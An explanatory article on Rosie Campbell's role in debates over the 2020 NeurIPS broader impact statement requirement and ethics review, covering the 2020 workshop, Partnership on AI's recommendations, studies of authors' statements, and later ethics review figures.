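# Rosie Campbell on NeurIPS broader impact statements and research ethics review

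## The 2020 NeurIPS requirement and the workshop Campbell co-organised

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest conferences in machine learning, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require every paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on the work's ethical aspects and its possible good and bad effects on society. It also introduced an ethics review that year. If a technical reviewer flagged a paper as ethically worrying, specialists could examine it, and the conference could reject it whatever its scientific merit. The statement lasted one year in that form before a checklist replaced it.

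Rosie Campbell co-organised the workshop where researchers debated both changes that December. At the time she led the safety-critical AI programme at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. She had previously been assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. She later joined OpenAI. MATS's page for research fellowship applicants, *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*, now lists her as managing director of Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies AI consciousness and welfare.

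### Why NeurIPS acted

The conference's organisers justified the statement by writing that AI research had come to matter more to society, so researchers should think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as about useful products. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) quotes the announcement.

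Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute in New York, told VentureBeat (2020) that the rules might have been a response to ethically questionable research at conferences over the previous year. She gave the example of an algorithm for generating comments, which could spread misinformation on social media. When Raji, Campbell and their co-organisers announced the workshop, they also traced the new rules to worries about harmful research in computer science, some of it published at NeurIPS.

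The idea of using peer review for this purpose was two years older. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and eleven colleagues proposed it in a blog post in March 2018. Hecht chaired the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger researchers in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a reissue of the post, compares computer scientists to doctors who report a treatment's benefits but not its side effects. Its examples are researchers who praise the savings from automating a task without mentioning the people who used to do it for a living, and researchers who praise the quality of generated video without mentioning forgeries.

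Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to make authors "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors already advertised the positive impacts, so in practice this was a demand to discuss the negative ones. Authors would have to support each claimed impact with references to earlier research or reputable journalism. As a first test of which impacts were "reasonable", Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors address any harm relevant to their paper that the media had reported widely. This test is lenient, and it has an obvious flaw, because nobody needs a researcher to foresee a harm that journalists have already covered.

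They expected the objection that no one can predict how other people will use a technology. They answered that computer scientists constantly make such predictions, every time they promise benefits in a grant application, and that some harms were obvious years ahead, such as the threat of self-driving vehicles to drivers' jobs. They also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even that was better than saying nothing.

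They treated grants and papers differently when the research would plainly do more harm than good. They argued that reviewers should be very critical of such grant proposals, because taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. They would still publish such papers, but a researcher who repeatedly chose these projects would find it harder to get a job, tenure or promotion. They would have reviewers reject papers that misrepresented their effects by omission. Their hypothetical example was a study that predicts illness from people's social media posts and promises earlier diagnosis, but never mentions privacy or insurance.

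Gibney (2018), in *The ethics of computer science*, reported Hecht's warning that without such a rule the field risked becoming like the oil and tobacco industries. Hecht hoped the rule would affect researchers' careers. He told Quartz that someone who must keep presenting work with openly stated harms will probably start to make different decisions.

### Two rules that are easy to confuse

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) introduced the statement as the fifth of eight changes to the reviewing process. "In order to provide a balanced perspective", authors had to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work" that covered its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The section did not count towards the eight-page limit.

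The other rule, further down the same page among the evaluation criteria, allowed NeurIPS to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of "scientific quality or contribution". The call gave as examples "methods, applications, or data that create or reinforce unfair bias" and work with "a primary purpose of harm or injury". Ofer, a user of the forum LessWrong, pointed out at the time that this language was new.

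NeurIPS (2020) said in its FAQ for authors that it could not reject a submission "solely on the basis of the Broader Impact Section", although anyone who read the two passages together could conclude that a poor statement might get a good paper rejected. Reviewers would check only whether the authors had addressed the subject adequately.

The reviewers' form also kept the two matters separate. Question 11 in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work. Reviewers could answer yes, no or partially, and the guidelines attached no penalty to any answer. Question 12 asked whether the submission raised ethical concerns, with the same examples as in the call, and told reviewers only to flag such concerns and keep them out of their scores. If the area chair, the researcher who oversees a batch of papers and their reviewers,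 agreed with the flag, the paper went to people with expertise in both ethics and machine learning. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that NeurIPS would accept a flagged paper only if this second group also assessed it positively.

An author could therefore write a very bad statement about harmless research without penalty, and a candid, careful statement did not protect a paper with a harmful purpose. Most of what worries people about AI research falls between these extremes, where the two rules did not match closely. A method for recognising people by their walk, for example, is not primarily meant to injure and need not be biased. Its use in mass surveillance belonged in the statement, but whether an ethics reviewer could reject the paper for that use depended on how broadly one read the call's examples, which NeurIPS did not present as a complete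 list.

The arrangement also nearly reversed the 2018 proposal. Hecht and colleagues had wanted to reject papers that didn't disclose their harms and publish harmful papers that did. NeurIPS would not reject a paper for what its statement left out, but it reserved the right to reject one for the harm itself. It still referred authors to the 2018 proposal for motivation and guidance, along with a blog post from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford.

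Some details of the requirement changed during the year. Littman had told VentureBeat that the statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, so that they could not reveal an author's identity to reviewers. NeurIPS then told authors to include the statement in the version submitted for review, and asked reviewers to judge it. Littman said the norms for writing the statements were not yet well established, and he expected them to form over the next several conferences.

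NeurIPS let authors state that the discussion did not apply if their paper was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen", and it supplied the wording "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". This is reasonable for a proof about how quickly an algorithm converges, since anything the author added about society would be guesswork. It is less reasonable for general work, because a training method that works on every kind of data has many applications, including face recognition. Hecht and colleagues, by contrast, had wanted even researchers in data storage and graphics processors, which are about as general as computing gets, to discuss how cheap storage and fast computation had encouraged companies to hoard personal data.

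### What institutional review boards leave out

Universities already had ethics committees, but these had a different focus from the NeurIPS requirement. An institutional review board (IRB) checks in advance that research protects the people who take part in it. Researchers describe the project, assess the risks to participants and propose ways to reduce them, and they need the board's approval before they begin. Prunkl and colleagues explain that IRBs concentrate on direct effects on participants, during or after the research, and focus much less on downstream consequences, the effects on society when other people later use the research.

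Hecht and colleagues illustrate this gap with a hypothetical project to build robots that care for older people at home. An IRB would ask whether the prototype is safe for the patients who try it and whether they have consented. It would have little reason to ask about home care workers, whose jobs the finished robot might replace, because they are not participants in the study. There are more than a million of these workers in the United States alone.

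IRBs had also been rarer in computer science than in medicine or the social sciences, though Prunkl and colleagues saw this changing as more computer scientists worked with human participants or their data. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) argues more broadly that universities gave AI researchers few institutional structures of any kind for dealing with harm to society. When NeurIPS introduced an ethics panel at its 2021 conference, it called IRBs "not always a good fit for machine learning". It added that effects in the world often come from the combined progress of many papers and are hard to attribute to any single one. This difficulty also counts against impact statements.

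The NeurIPS requirement had closer precedents than the IRB. Several ACM conferences on computer networks already made their own ethical assessments of papers that involved users or their data. The US National Science Foundation had long judged grant applications partly on "broader impacts", but its wording encourages applicants to describe benefits and gives them little reason to mention harms. In Prunkl and colleagues' comparison of these schemes, the NeurIPS requirement has the widest scope. It applies to nearly all papers and covers both good and bad effects, including downstream consequences as well as harm done during the research.

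Conference review also comes late. An IRB or a funder can change a project before it starts, whereas a conference receives a paper after the researchers have collected the data and trained the model. NeurIPS let authors post their papers online before and during review, so rejecting a paper on ethical grounds could withhold the conference's endorsement but not keep the work out of circulation.

### The workshop of 12 December 2020

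The workshop, "Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research", ran all day on the last day of NeurIPS 2020, which was held online because of the pandemic. Campbell's co-organisers were Carolyn Ashurst, from the Oxford group whose blog post NeurIPS had recommended to authors; Raji, by then at Mozilla; Solon Barocas of Microsoft; and Stuart Russell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Campbell used to work. Ashurst is also one of Prunkl's co-authors, so an organiser of the workshop helped write the fullest early analysis of the requirement.

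The five described a divided field in their joint announcement, NeurIPS's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*. Some researchers saw the new rules as a crucial first step, and others doubted that AI researchers were the right people to judge the effects of their own work. The organisers asked more broadly how concern about harm should affect what researchers study, how they conduct their research, how they evaluate one another's contributions, and how they publish. In their call for papers, on the NeurIPS (2020) workshop site, they also asked whether any of these practices were "actually effective in improving societal outcomes", and what AI could learn from fields such as nuclear energy and synthetic biology.

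Six one-hour panels filled most of the day. In *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, her write-up for PAI dated 28 January, Campbell (2021) explained that people in AI had been arguing about impact statements on social media, a format she found "not always conducive to productive disagreement" on so nuanced a subject. She hoped the panels' longer, structured conversations among varied panellists would do better. Attendees could join in by text chat. The organisers also accepted 15 papers, including a survey of authors about the new requirement, and attendees could walk around a virtual room and talk to their authors.

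Campbell chaired two of the panels. The first was about ethical oversight in peer review, and NeurIPS's *Ethical oversight in the peer review process* (2020) describes its subject as interventions such as broader impact statements "and their effectiveness". The panellists were Hecht, who wrote the original proposal; Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, an ethics adviser to NeurIPS who had first-hand experience of the conference's version; Heather Douglas of Michigan State University; and Sarah Brown of the University of Rhode Island.

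Her second panel took language research as a case study in responsible publication. The topic was close to Campbell's work at PAI on norms for publishing AI research that others might misuse. The organisers' call had listed staged release, in which developers release a system in steps, as one option. The panellists were Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Bryan McCann, formerly of Salesforce, Colin Raffel of the University of North Carolina and Google Brain, Natalie Schluter of Google Brain and the IT University of Copenhagen, and Zeerak Waseem of the University of Sheffield. Language models were a timely choice because, as VentureBeat (2020) reported, the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 had won one of the conference's three best paper awards that Monday.

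The rest of VentureBeat's account of the week was mostly about Google, which had just fired Timnit Gebru, the co-lead of its Ethical AI team. Some researchers were refusing to review Google's papers in protest. Gebru was also on the workshop's programme, in Barocas's panel on anticipating risks. Campbell posted recordings of the panels with her write-up, in which she neither summarised the speakers' arguments nor took a position on whether the statements were worth having.

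## Requiring authors to discuss the impact of their work

People who favour required impact statements expect that a researcher who has to write about harms will spend time thinking about them, and may then add a safeguard or choose a different next project. Readers also benefit if the statement tells them something new. Prunkl and colleagues argue that AI researchers are well placed to warn others because they know where a method fails and what someone could build with it. An early warning gives other researchers time to develop defences and lawmakers time to act before a product is widely used. Over the years, the field should also get better at assessing impacts, as authors read one another's statements and find out where they disagree about a risk.

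An author can learn from writing an honest impact statement even if nobody reads it. Readers learn from the statement only if it is true and specific, which a conference can't ensure by requiring authors to write one.

### Campbell's case

A few weeks after her write-up of the workshop, Campbell argued for this kind of discussion in a talk at the University of Oxford in March 2021. Her premise was that AI research is high-stakes and "dual use", meaning that people can use the same work for good or harm. She compared it with medicine, where researchers testing a new drug routinely report its side effects, and said it would be "very strange" to publish a clinical trial without discussing the drug's possible downsides.

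The comparison, which Hecht and colleagues had also used, is a good argument for candour, but it makes the task look easier than it is. Clinical trials measure side effects in patients who took the drug, whereas machine learning researchers have usually measured nothing about society and have to predict what strangers will do with their method. A closer parallel would be a chemist who publishes a new compound and has to say how others might use it, whether as a medicine or as a poison.

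Campbell wanted to work with both gatekeepers and practitioners "in tandem" to change norms. Gatekeepers, her term for people such as funders, journal editors and conference chairs, can impose a policy on everyone at once, as NeurIPS had just done. Practitioners, the researchers and engineers who do the work, can change the culture of their own labs and press employers who badly need them. She thought that relying too much on mandates provokes a backlash from practitioners who never agreed to them, and that relying too much on grassroots change is slow.

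Campbell noticed two reasons why researchers don't discuss the risks of their work. Some would like to but don't know how to foresee indirect effects. Others see their job as extending knowledge and think the consequences are somebody else's responsibility. Training might help the first group, but it will do little for the second, who would have to be required or persuaded to discuss risks.

### The fifth recommendation

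Partnership on AI published the white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in May 2021. Campbell led the project and the writing, but she did so for an institution and with text and advice from people at many organisations, so not every line is necessarily her own opinion. The paper makes six recommendations. Individual researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and should make such discussion normal among colleagues. Research leaders should review consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify harms. Conferences and journals should judge how well authors engage with consequences, and should set up a separate review for risky papers.

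The fifth recommendation is to require authors to discuss the consequences of their work. They could do this in the paper itself, a supplement, or a separate statement. Reviewers would assess the discussion's breadth, depth, relevance, and citations, much as they assess how well a paper deals with earlier literature. If the discussion fell short, they would count that in their assessment and tell the authors. This is stricter than the 2020 rule, which carried no penalty. PAI left decisions about whether research was too dangerous to publish to the separate review.

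PAI would expect more discussion from papers that claim a larger contribution. Campbell had suggested this rule of thumb earlier, at Oxford, saying that the more impressive a paper is, the greater its authors' responsibility to consider its effects. It also matters how close the work is to an application and how much is at stake there, but PAI gives special weight to the contribution because papers in one area share most of their risks. If every author in face recognition described mass surveillance from scratch, many papers would repeat the same discussion. PAI would rather have authors write about the capability their own paper adds and cite someone else's thorough discussion of the rest.

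Suppose a team cuts the error rate of a face recognition system from 1.0% to 0.9% on a standard test. It could cite a good paper on surveillance and add a few sentences about what the lower error rate changes, such as whether the improvement is mainly for groups that earlier systems often misidentified. A reviewer would check that the cited paper covers the uses of this method.

A major advance needs much more discussion of its impact, because no earlier paper has covered what is new about it. For example, the impact section of the 2020 GPT-3 paper ran to 4,337 words, the longest at the conference, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of the GPT-3 paper's authors contributed mainly this analysis. Few university groups could spare anyone for that, but few of them publish advances as large as GPT-3.

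The rule works badly when a small technical gain has a large effect. An improvement of a tenth of a percentage point, for example, might make a face recognition system reliable enough for a police force to buy. Partnership on AI (PAI) concedes in a footnote that an incremental improvement could push a technology with known harmful uses past a tipping point. Because authors add little by listing familiar harms again, PAI would leave such papers to the separate review, which could consider delaying or withholding publication. But if the contribution is to make the technology vastly more scalable, PAI wants the authors to discuss that.

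This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Somebody has to notice that a paper is near a threshold before the separate reviewers can see it, and the authors, who know the error rates best, would only need to write a few lines. A series of small advances is also a problem, because each team can cite the previous team's discussion and nobody has to reconsider it as the technology improves.

PAI also admits that authors might play down their contribution to escape the extra work. Reviewers accept papers partly for their novelty, which limits how far authors can do this, but they can still claim a breakthrough in the abstract and a modest improvement in the impact section. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) quotes a 2020 statement which said that the method improved on existing capabilities but added no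 "radical new capability", so it was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology. This may well have been true, and under PAI's rule it would be a legitimate reason to be brief. A reviewer who suspects otherwise can quickly compare the impact section with the abstract.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that computer scientists have no training in predicting social effects. Prunkl and colleagues compare the requirement to making ethicists state whether a computationally feasible method exists for implementing fairness, which people might think inappropriate. They also describe an earlier experiment in which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, asked nanoscience applicants to list possible environmental, health and societal impacts. Very few addressed the environment, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote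 about minor risks such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth".

PAI replies that researchers know their own work better than anyone, and that nobody expects a complete list of harms. It compares anticipating impacts to exercising a muscle that gradually grows stronger. Practice could plausibly have that effect if authors get feedback, but NeurIPS gave them very little in 2020. The nanoscience applicants who dealt with larger impacts had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects, which suggests that working with a colleague from another department may help more than practice alone.

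Other researchers object to the burden. PAI acknowledges that writing a statement takes time away from research and that reviewers are already overstretched. It suggests a database of experts who could help, but notes that some of them would have no institution paying for their time. Its rule of proportion answers the objection better, at least for authors, because most papers are incremental and would need only a few sentences. Reviewers would still have to read the statements and, under the fifth recommendation, judge them.

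Peter Millican, the philosopher who chaired the University of Oxford seminar, asked whether impact statements were realistic for theoretical work on fundamental algorithms with "zillions of possible applications". Ashurst, who spoke after Campbell, said she had wondered the same thing when NeurIPS announced the requirement. She would still encourage theorists to think about the effects of the field they contribute to, but said experts from other fields would have to help work out the effects of particular applications.

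PAI accepts a similar distinction. It would expect less from a paper on a new version of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, than from one on a method for predicting people's socio-economic behaviour. The first is so far from any application that its possible consequences are too many to list, while the second has a narrower range of uses, many of them high-stakes. This seems right, because a theorist's paragraph about machine learning in general would be equally true of many other papers and tell readers nothing new.

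Some researchers worry that free inquiry will suffer. They may feel pressure to pursue only work with clear social benefits, even though much of what people now enjoy came from fundamental research with no obvious use. Reviewers might also misjudge harmless work. PAI answers that it is responsible to publish most research as widely as possible, and that restrictions should be rare. The fifth recommendation itself calls only for a discussion of impact and does not cover who decides whether work can be published.

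The underlying disagreement is about what a scientist's job includes. Campbell said that she too would like to do research "in a vacuum", but that researchers are "all citizens of society" and have to play a part in it. That won't persuade someone who thinks a citizen can meet this duty by voting for sensible laws on how people use technology. Her better argument was that in AI the same companies often do the research and sell the product, with little time between the two, so checks on deployment alone may come late.

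A confident statement can also create a false sense of security by convincing readers that someone has dealt with the risks. Prunkl and colleagues add that authors have reasons to be selective about the risks they mention. Employers may worry about sales or lawsuits, so a company's researchers can write at length about a minor problem and leave out one that threatens the business. PAI admits that a serious risk could become more dangerous if everyone wrongly believes they have covered it. It recommends that researchers keep reflecting as their work develops, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with a statement they write once, for a deadline.

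Finally, a frank list of misuses might give malicious people ideas. Campbell took this seriously when Millican raised it. She said someone who wanted to cause trouble could read the latest papers and find "a nice menu of ways" to do it. She suggested that conferences might ask authors to write statements without necessarily publishing them, or might redact certain kinds of impact, but she added, "I don't really have a strong view on that", and invited other ideas. The white paper calls such a discussion a possible information hazard, a risk from spreading true information that could help someone cause harm. It proposes, more definitely than Campbell had, that conferences could redact parts before publication while still requiring the full text for review.

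An unpublished statement would still make the author think, but it would not help readers, including people who might develop a defence, and outsiders could not check whether it was honest. Redacting a few details seems the better of her two suggestions. The 2020 statements also do not make the problem look urgent, because criminals would already know about the misuses that Nanayakkara and colleagues quote, such as fake news and impersonation.

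### What authors wrote in 2020

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers how they had dealt with the requirement. Their anonymous online survey, circulated through research channels and social media, got 50 responses, 74% from people who had submitted to NeurIPS. Most of these submitters had spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half said it was not challenging. More than three quarters believed that the statement had not affected the decision on their paper. One respondent compared writing the statement to writing fiction.

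With so few volunteers, the percentages are weak evidence about machine learning researchers in general. Still, two hours is a small burden compared with the months that go into a paper. Authors may have spent so little time because they saw no reason to do more, in which case PAI's stricter rule would increase both the effort and the complaints. The survey better supports the objection about expertise, since some respondents felt unqualified and 92% said that examples of statements would have helped them most. Although 56% disagreed with framing the requirement as "broader impact", they did not necessarily oppose the requirement itself.

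Ashurst and colleagues examined the statements in all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS published that year. The statements averaged 169 words, and the shortest was "Not applicable". The researchers read every statement of 60 words or fewer to decide whether its authors had in effect opted out, and counted 185 that had, or 10%. The share was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, against 2% in applications. These figures fit the objection that theorists have less to say, although three quarters of theory papers included some sort of statement when their authors could have declined in a sentence.

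These statements were not necessarily useful. Nanayakkara and colleagues took a random sample of 300 and sorted passages by theme until new statements added little. In 9% of the sample, authors said their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 10%, authors called their work theoretical but still mentioned possible effects on society or indirect consequences. One such paper said its results could help people design tools to protect against leaks of private information.

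Efficiency was the most common theme they counted, appearing in 30% of statements across the whole sample. Authors often treated it as good in itself without saying who would benefit. Bias came up in 24% of statements and privacy in 19%. Only 6% discussed effects on work and employment, although lost jobs had been a leading example in the 2018 proposal. Either authors thought their own papers irrelevant to employment or the subject did not occur to many of them.

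Many authors emphasized positive impacts. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. This measure is crude, as they acknowledge, because an author can promise better cancer diagnosis without using a synonym for "positive". Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements and found that some mentioned no negative consequences and others mentioned one briefly near the end. They did not count how many were one-sided, so neither study gives a reliable estimate of the proportion.

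*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) looked more closely at what authors missed in 35 papers that had appeared online before the workshop's submission deadline. Some authors took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies or governments, or thought of harm only as war and mass disaster. Others blamed future users for any misuse. One paper stated that even if its method failed, "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". But some authors admitted uncertainty or gave concrete examples, such as data labelers who might lose their jobs.

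The sample is small, and authors may have revised their statements later, so it shows which mistakes occurred but not how common they were. It directly supports the worry about false security, because a reader who trusted the more confident statements would have concluded that there was nothing to worry about. Boyarskaya and colleagues suspect that authors fail to imagine harms, which would support the objection about expertise. The statements alone aren't enough to confirm this, because an author who can't think of a harm may write the same sentence as one who would rather not mention it.

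Corporate pressure is just as hard to detect. Ashurst and colleagues found opt-outs in 11% of purely academic papers and 7% of purely industrial ones, although the industrial figure rests on only eight papers. Company researchers were no more likely to opt out, but opt-out rates don't show whether they avoided subjects that would embarrass their employers.

None of the four studies covers research that people decided not to do, so none can show whether the requirement affected free inquiry or changed anyone's research for the better. The requirement did change what papers contained. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast the statements with an earlier study of influential machine learning papers, which found that explicit discussion of social benefits or harms was extremely rare. But authors seem to have written most of the statements at the end of their projects.

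To find out whether writing a statement affected researchers' next projects, someone would have to interview them afterward or compare their later work with that of similar researchers who never wrote one. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested interviews and tracking the statements from year to year. Tracking became harder almost immediately, because the 2021 checklist let authors put the discussion anywhere in the paper. The conference still asks for the discussion. The checklist reproduced in *RoboWits* (2026), a paper on robotic problem solving, includes a question on whether the authors discuss both positive and negative impacts on society.

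## Sending papers to ethics reviewers

Unlike the broader impact statement, the ethics review could keep a harmful paper out of NeurIPS. In 2020 the organisers appointed an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in areas such as AI policy, fairness and the ethics of machine learning. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reprints the organisers' account of how the review worked.

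### The 2020 process and its outcomes

When a technical reviewer flagged a paper, it went to the ethics reviewers only if its technical reviews were strong. After the ethics reviewers assessed it, the programme chairs, who run the reviewing for the whole conference, made the final decision. Before rejecting a paper on ethical grounds, the programme chairs also consulted its technical reviewers and the area chairs.

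Thirteen papers reached the ethics reviewers. NeurIPS rejected four of them for ethical reasons and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. The organisers did not report what happened to the other two. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the conference received 9,467 submissions in 2020, so about one in 728 got an ethics review and about one in 2,400 was rejected for ethical reasons.

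Technical reviewers probably flagged more than 13 papers, since the organisers dropped those with weak reviews. This saved the ethics reviewers from working on papers that NeurIPS was likely to reject anyway. But it also meant that a weak paper with a serious ethical problem might be rejected without its authors ever hearing about the problem, and they could improve the experiments and submit it elsewhere. Because of limited staff, ICLR, another large machine learning conference, similarly gave priority in 2023 to papers that scored above 4.5 out of 10.

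Seven papers were accepted conditionally, some on thoroughly revising the impact statement and others on no longer using a problematic dataset. Authors who refused to revise their statements could presumably have had their papers rejected, so the two rules were less separate in practice than on the reviewers' form.

The blogger at Computational Complexity complained that outsiders couldn't tell what criteria NeurIPS had used for the four rejections. The authors might have violated professional ethics or used biased data, which would be legitimate grounds, but the blogger saw a "fine line" between rejecting papers on those grounds and rejecting them for their conclusions or research questions. The complaint is fair, since NeurIPS could have described the four cases without naming anyone, and future authors would have known what to avoid.

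### A separate panel for risky papers

The sixth recommendation in the white paper that Campbell led for Partnership on AI (PAI) is to send papers that pose a significant risk but otherwise deserve acceptance to a separate panel from several disciplines. The panel would have more options than accepting or rejecting a paper. PAI reasons that judging a paper's consequences, and deciding what to do about them, takes different expertise from technical reviewing.

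The panel would first look for a way to publish the paper in some form. It could redact the parts most useful for misuse, have the authors release the work in stages, or restrict the code to vetted people. PAI thinks this could matter most for papers that demonstrate an attack, because defenders need the warning but criminals would benefit from working code. Redaction helps less if the authors have already posted the full paper online, as NeurIPS allowed.

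A conference can also publish a paper together with its own objections. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 study of internet censorship in which researchers used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites those browsers could reach. After long debates, the ACM networking conference SIGCOMM published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. The statement informs readers of the problem but doesn't help the people whose browsers the researchers used.

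PAI strongly cautions against judging a paper solely by the risks its authors list. Suppose two teams submit the same method for copying someone's voice from ten seconds of audio. One team warns that fraudsters could use it to phone a victim's parents and ask for money. The other team knows this too, but writes only about restoring speech to patients who have lost it. A panel that relied on the authors' accounts would hold back the candid paper and publish the other, although a fraudster could do the same harm with either. Other researchers would soon notice and stop mentioning fraud.

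The panel therefore has to work out the danger from the method itself, so both teams would get the same decision about publication. But under PAI's fifth recommendation, the technical reviewers would mark down the less candid team for leaving out an obvious risk.

Independent assessment takes a lot of work, however. In 2021 NeurIPS did not require its ethics reviewers to read papers in full, but *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that they struggled to judge a paper without doing so. PAI expected suitable reviewers to be hard to find, because researchers have more to gain from writing papers than from reviewing them. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that NeurIPS invited 328 people to review in 2022 and 128 agreed. Reviewers can also be scarce in particular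 fields. In 2021, technical reviewers flagged 34 papers for fairness and bias, which 92 of the ethics reviewers knew about, and 28 for legal compliance, which only 13 knew about.

Even with enough reviewers, a panel needs some idea of which research is risky, and PAI admits that the field has no consensus on this. It suggests that AI researchers might define risk levels like the biosafety levels used in the life sciences. Work might belong at a higher level if it makes an activity vastly more scalable, can be used to impersonate people, or could infringe on human rights.

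PAI also asks the field to consider an advisory body like the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. That board advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse, and has advised on whether to publish particular studies. The US created it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. PAI would rather the AI field act before a disaster happens.

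The white paper describes several limits of this model. The board is American, so other countries would need equivalents. It is also unclear how much power its advice has. During a controversy over research on the H5N1 bird flu virus, the board recommended redactions but reversed itself after the authors revised their manuscript, so nobody found out whether they and the journals would have followed the original advice. An AI board would probably have even less influence, since companies can publish research on their own websites without going through a journal.

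### Three categories of concern

PAI designed its panel to consider downstream consequences, but technical reviewers flag papers for many other reasons, including plagiarism and underpaid data labellers. In *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (2022), Ashurst, Barocas, Campbell (by then at OpenAI) and Raji sort these concerns into categories and ask who should deal with each. They were four of the five organisers of the 2020 workshop, and they say its discussions heavily informed the paper.

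They argue that some of the disagreement about ethics in machine learning persists because people conflate different concerns. PAI had already noticed this with the phrase "broader impact". Some researchers took it to mean benefits to society, as in American grant applications, while others thought it meant only risks. A third group included everything from reproducibility to working conditions. People can easily disagree about whether impact statements work if they have different purposes in mind for them. Authors also find it harder to comply with a rule when they don't know its purpose.

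Ashurst and colleagues divide the concerns into research integrity, which is about reliable findings; research process harms, which are harms to people from how the research is done; and downstream consequences. The three categories contain ten components. The table gives one or two of the mechanisms that Ashurst and colleagues match to each.

| Category | Component | Example of a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
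| Research integrity | Avoiding misrepresentation and fraud | Formal censure and bans |
| Research integrity | Reproducibility and replicability | Requirements to release code and data |
| Research integrity | Stating assumptions and limitations | A required discussion of limitations |
| Research process harms | Obligations to research subjects | Institutional review boards (IRBs) |
| Research process harms | Treatment of workers, such as data labellers | Labour laws, disclosure of pay |
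| Research process harms | Effects on people outside the study | Safety standards |
| Research process harms | Proper use of data, code and other assets | Data protection law |
| Downstream consequences | Choice of research questions | Ethics and society review by funders |
| Downstream consequences | Continuing attention to later effects | Impact statements |
| Downstream consequences | Reducing harmful effects | Ethics review, laws on deployment |

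Scientists can handle most research integrity problems themselves because they have the skills to check one another's results. Dealing with process harms also requires lawmakers, funders and universities, partly because many of the people at risk are not scientists. A conference often gets involved too late to help them. The ethics chairs of NAACL (2021), a language technology conference, pointed out that an ethics section cannot remedy privacy violations that researchers committed while collecting data.

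Responsibility for downstream consequences is less clear, because those consequences depend on how other people use the research. Ashurst and colleagues say that research institutions, funders and publishers have the main roles before deployment. A funder can refuse to support some kinds of research or ask applicants for an impact statement. A conference can encourage beneficial work with a special track or convene a board to decide whether a paper poses an unacceptable risk. Once someone deploys the technology, laws and industry self-governance become more important, and advocacy groups can draw attention to its effects.

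Downstream consequences are also the category they find most neglected. Few institutions had adopted mechanisms such as ethics statements, and there was little agreement on how these should work or whether they would be effective. It was also unclear how much to ask of different kinds of research. But the paper warns against placing a disproportionate burden on researchers to make up for missing laws on deployed systems. This qualifies Campbell's argument at Oxford that checks on deployment alone may come too late, though it is consistent to want both better laws and some reflection by researchers.

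Some process harms get more attention than others. Participants in experiments have had protection for decades. People whose data ends up in a training set have less, and data workers and bystanders have less still. Conferences were only starting to develop policies on datasets with biased or offensive content. The mechanisms for research integrity are the best established, but Ashurst and colleagues worry about machine learning's reliance on benchmarks, which can reward improvements that don't replicate, and about the influence of companies that control much of the field's resources.

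A remedy for one concern can make another worse, and the paper mentions privacy as an example. Suppose researchers want to infer drug use from people's phone location records. An IRB worries about the participants' privacy, so the researchers develop a way to train the system without anyone seeing an individual's records. More people then agree to take part, which makes the system more accurate. An employer could then use it on staff who never joined the study. The training method protects participants' privacy but leads to a system that threatens other people's, so reviewers who only asked whether the researchers had "addressed privacy" would miss the problem.

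Ashurst and colleagues do not measure how much disagreement comes from confusion. Clearer terms would settle only part of the disagreement, because two researchers could accept all ten components and still disagree about whether scientists are responsible for downstream consequences.

### Ethics review since 2021

NeurIPS greatly expanded its ethics review after the first year. The submission counts for 2022 to 2024 include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. A dash means the organisers' reports and fact sheets contain no figure.

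| Year | Submissions | Ethics reviewers | Flagged papers | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 22 | 13 reviewed | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 105 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 128 | 474 (4.4%) | 2 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 396 | 502 (3.8%) | – |
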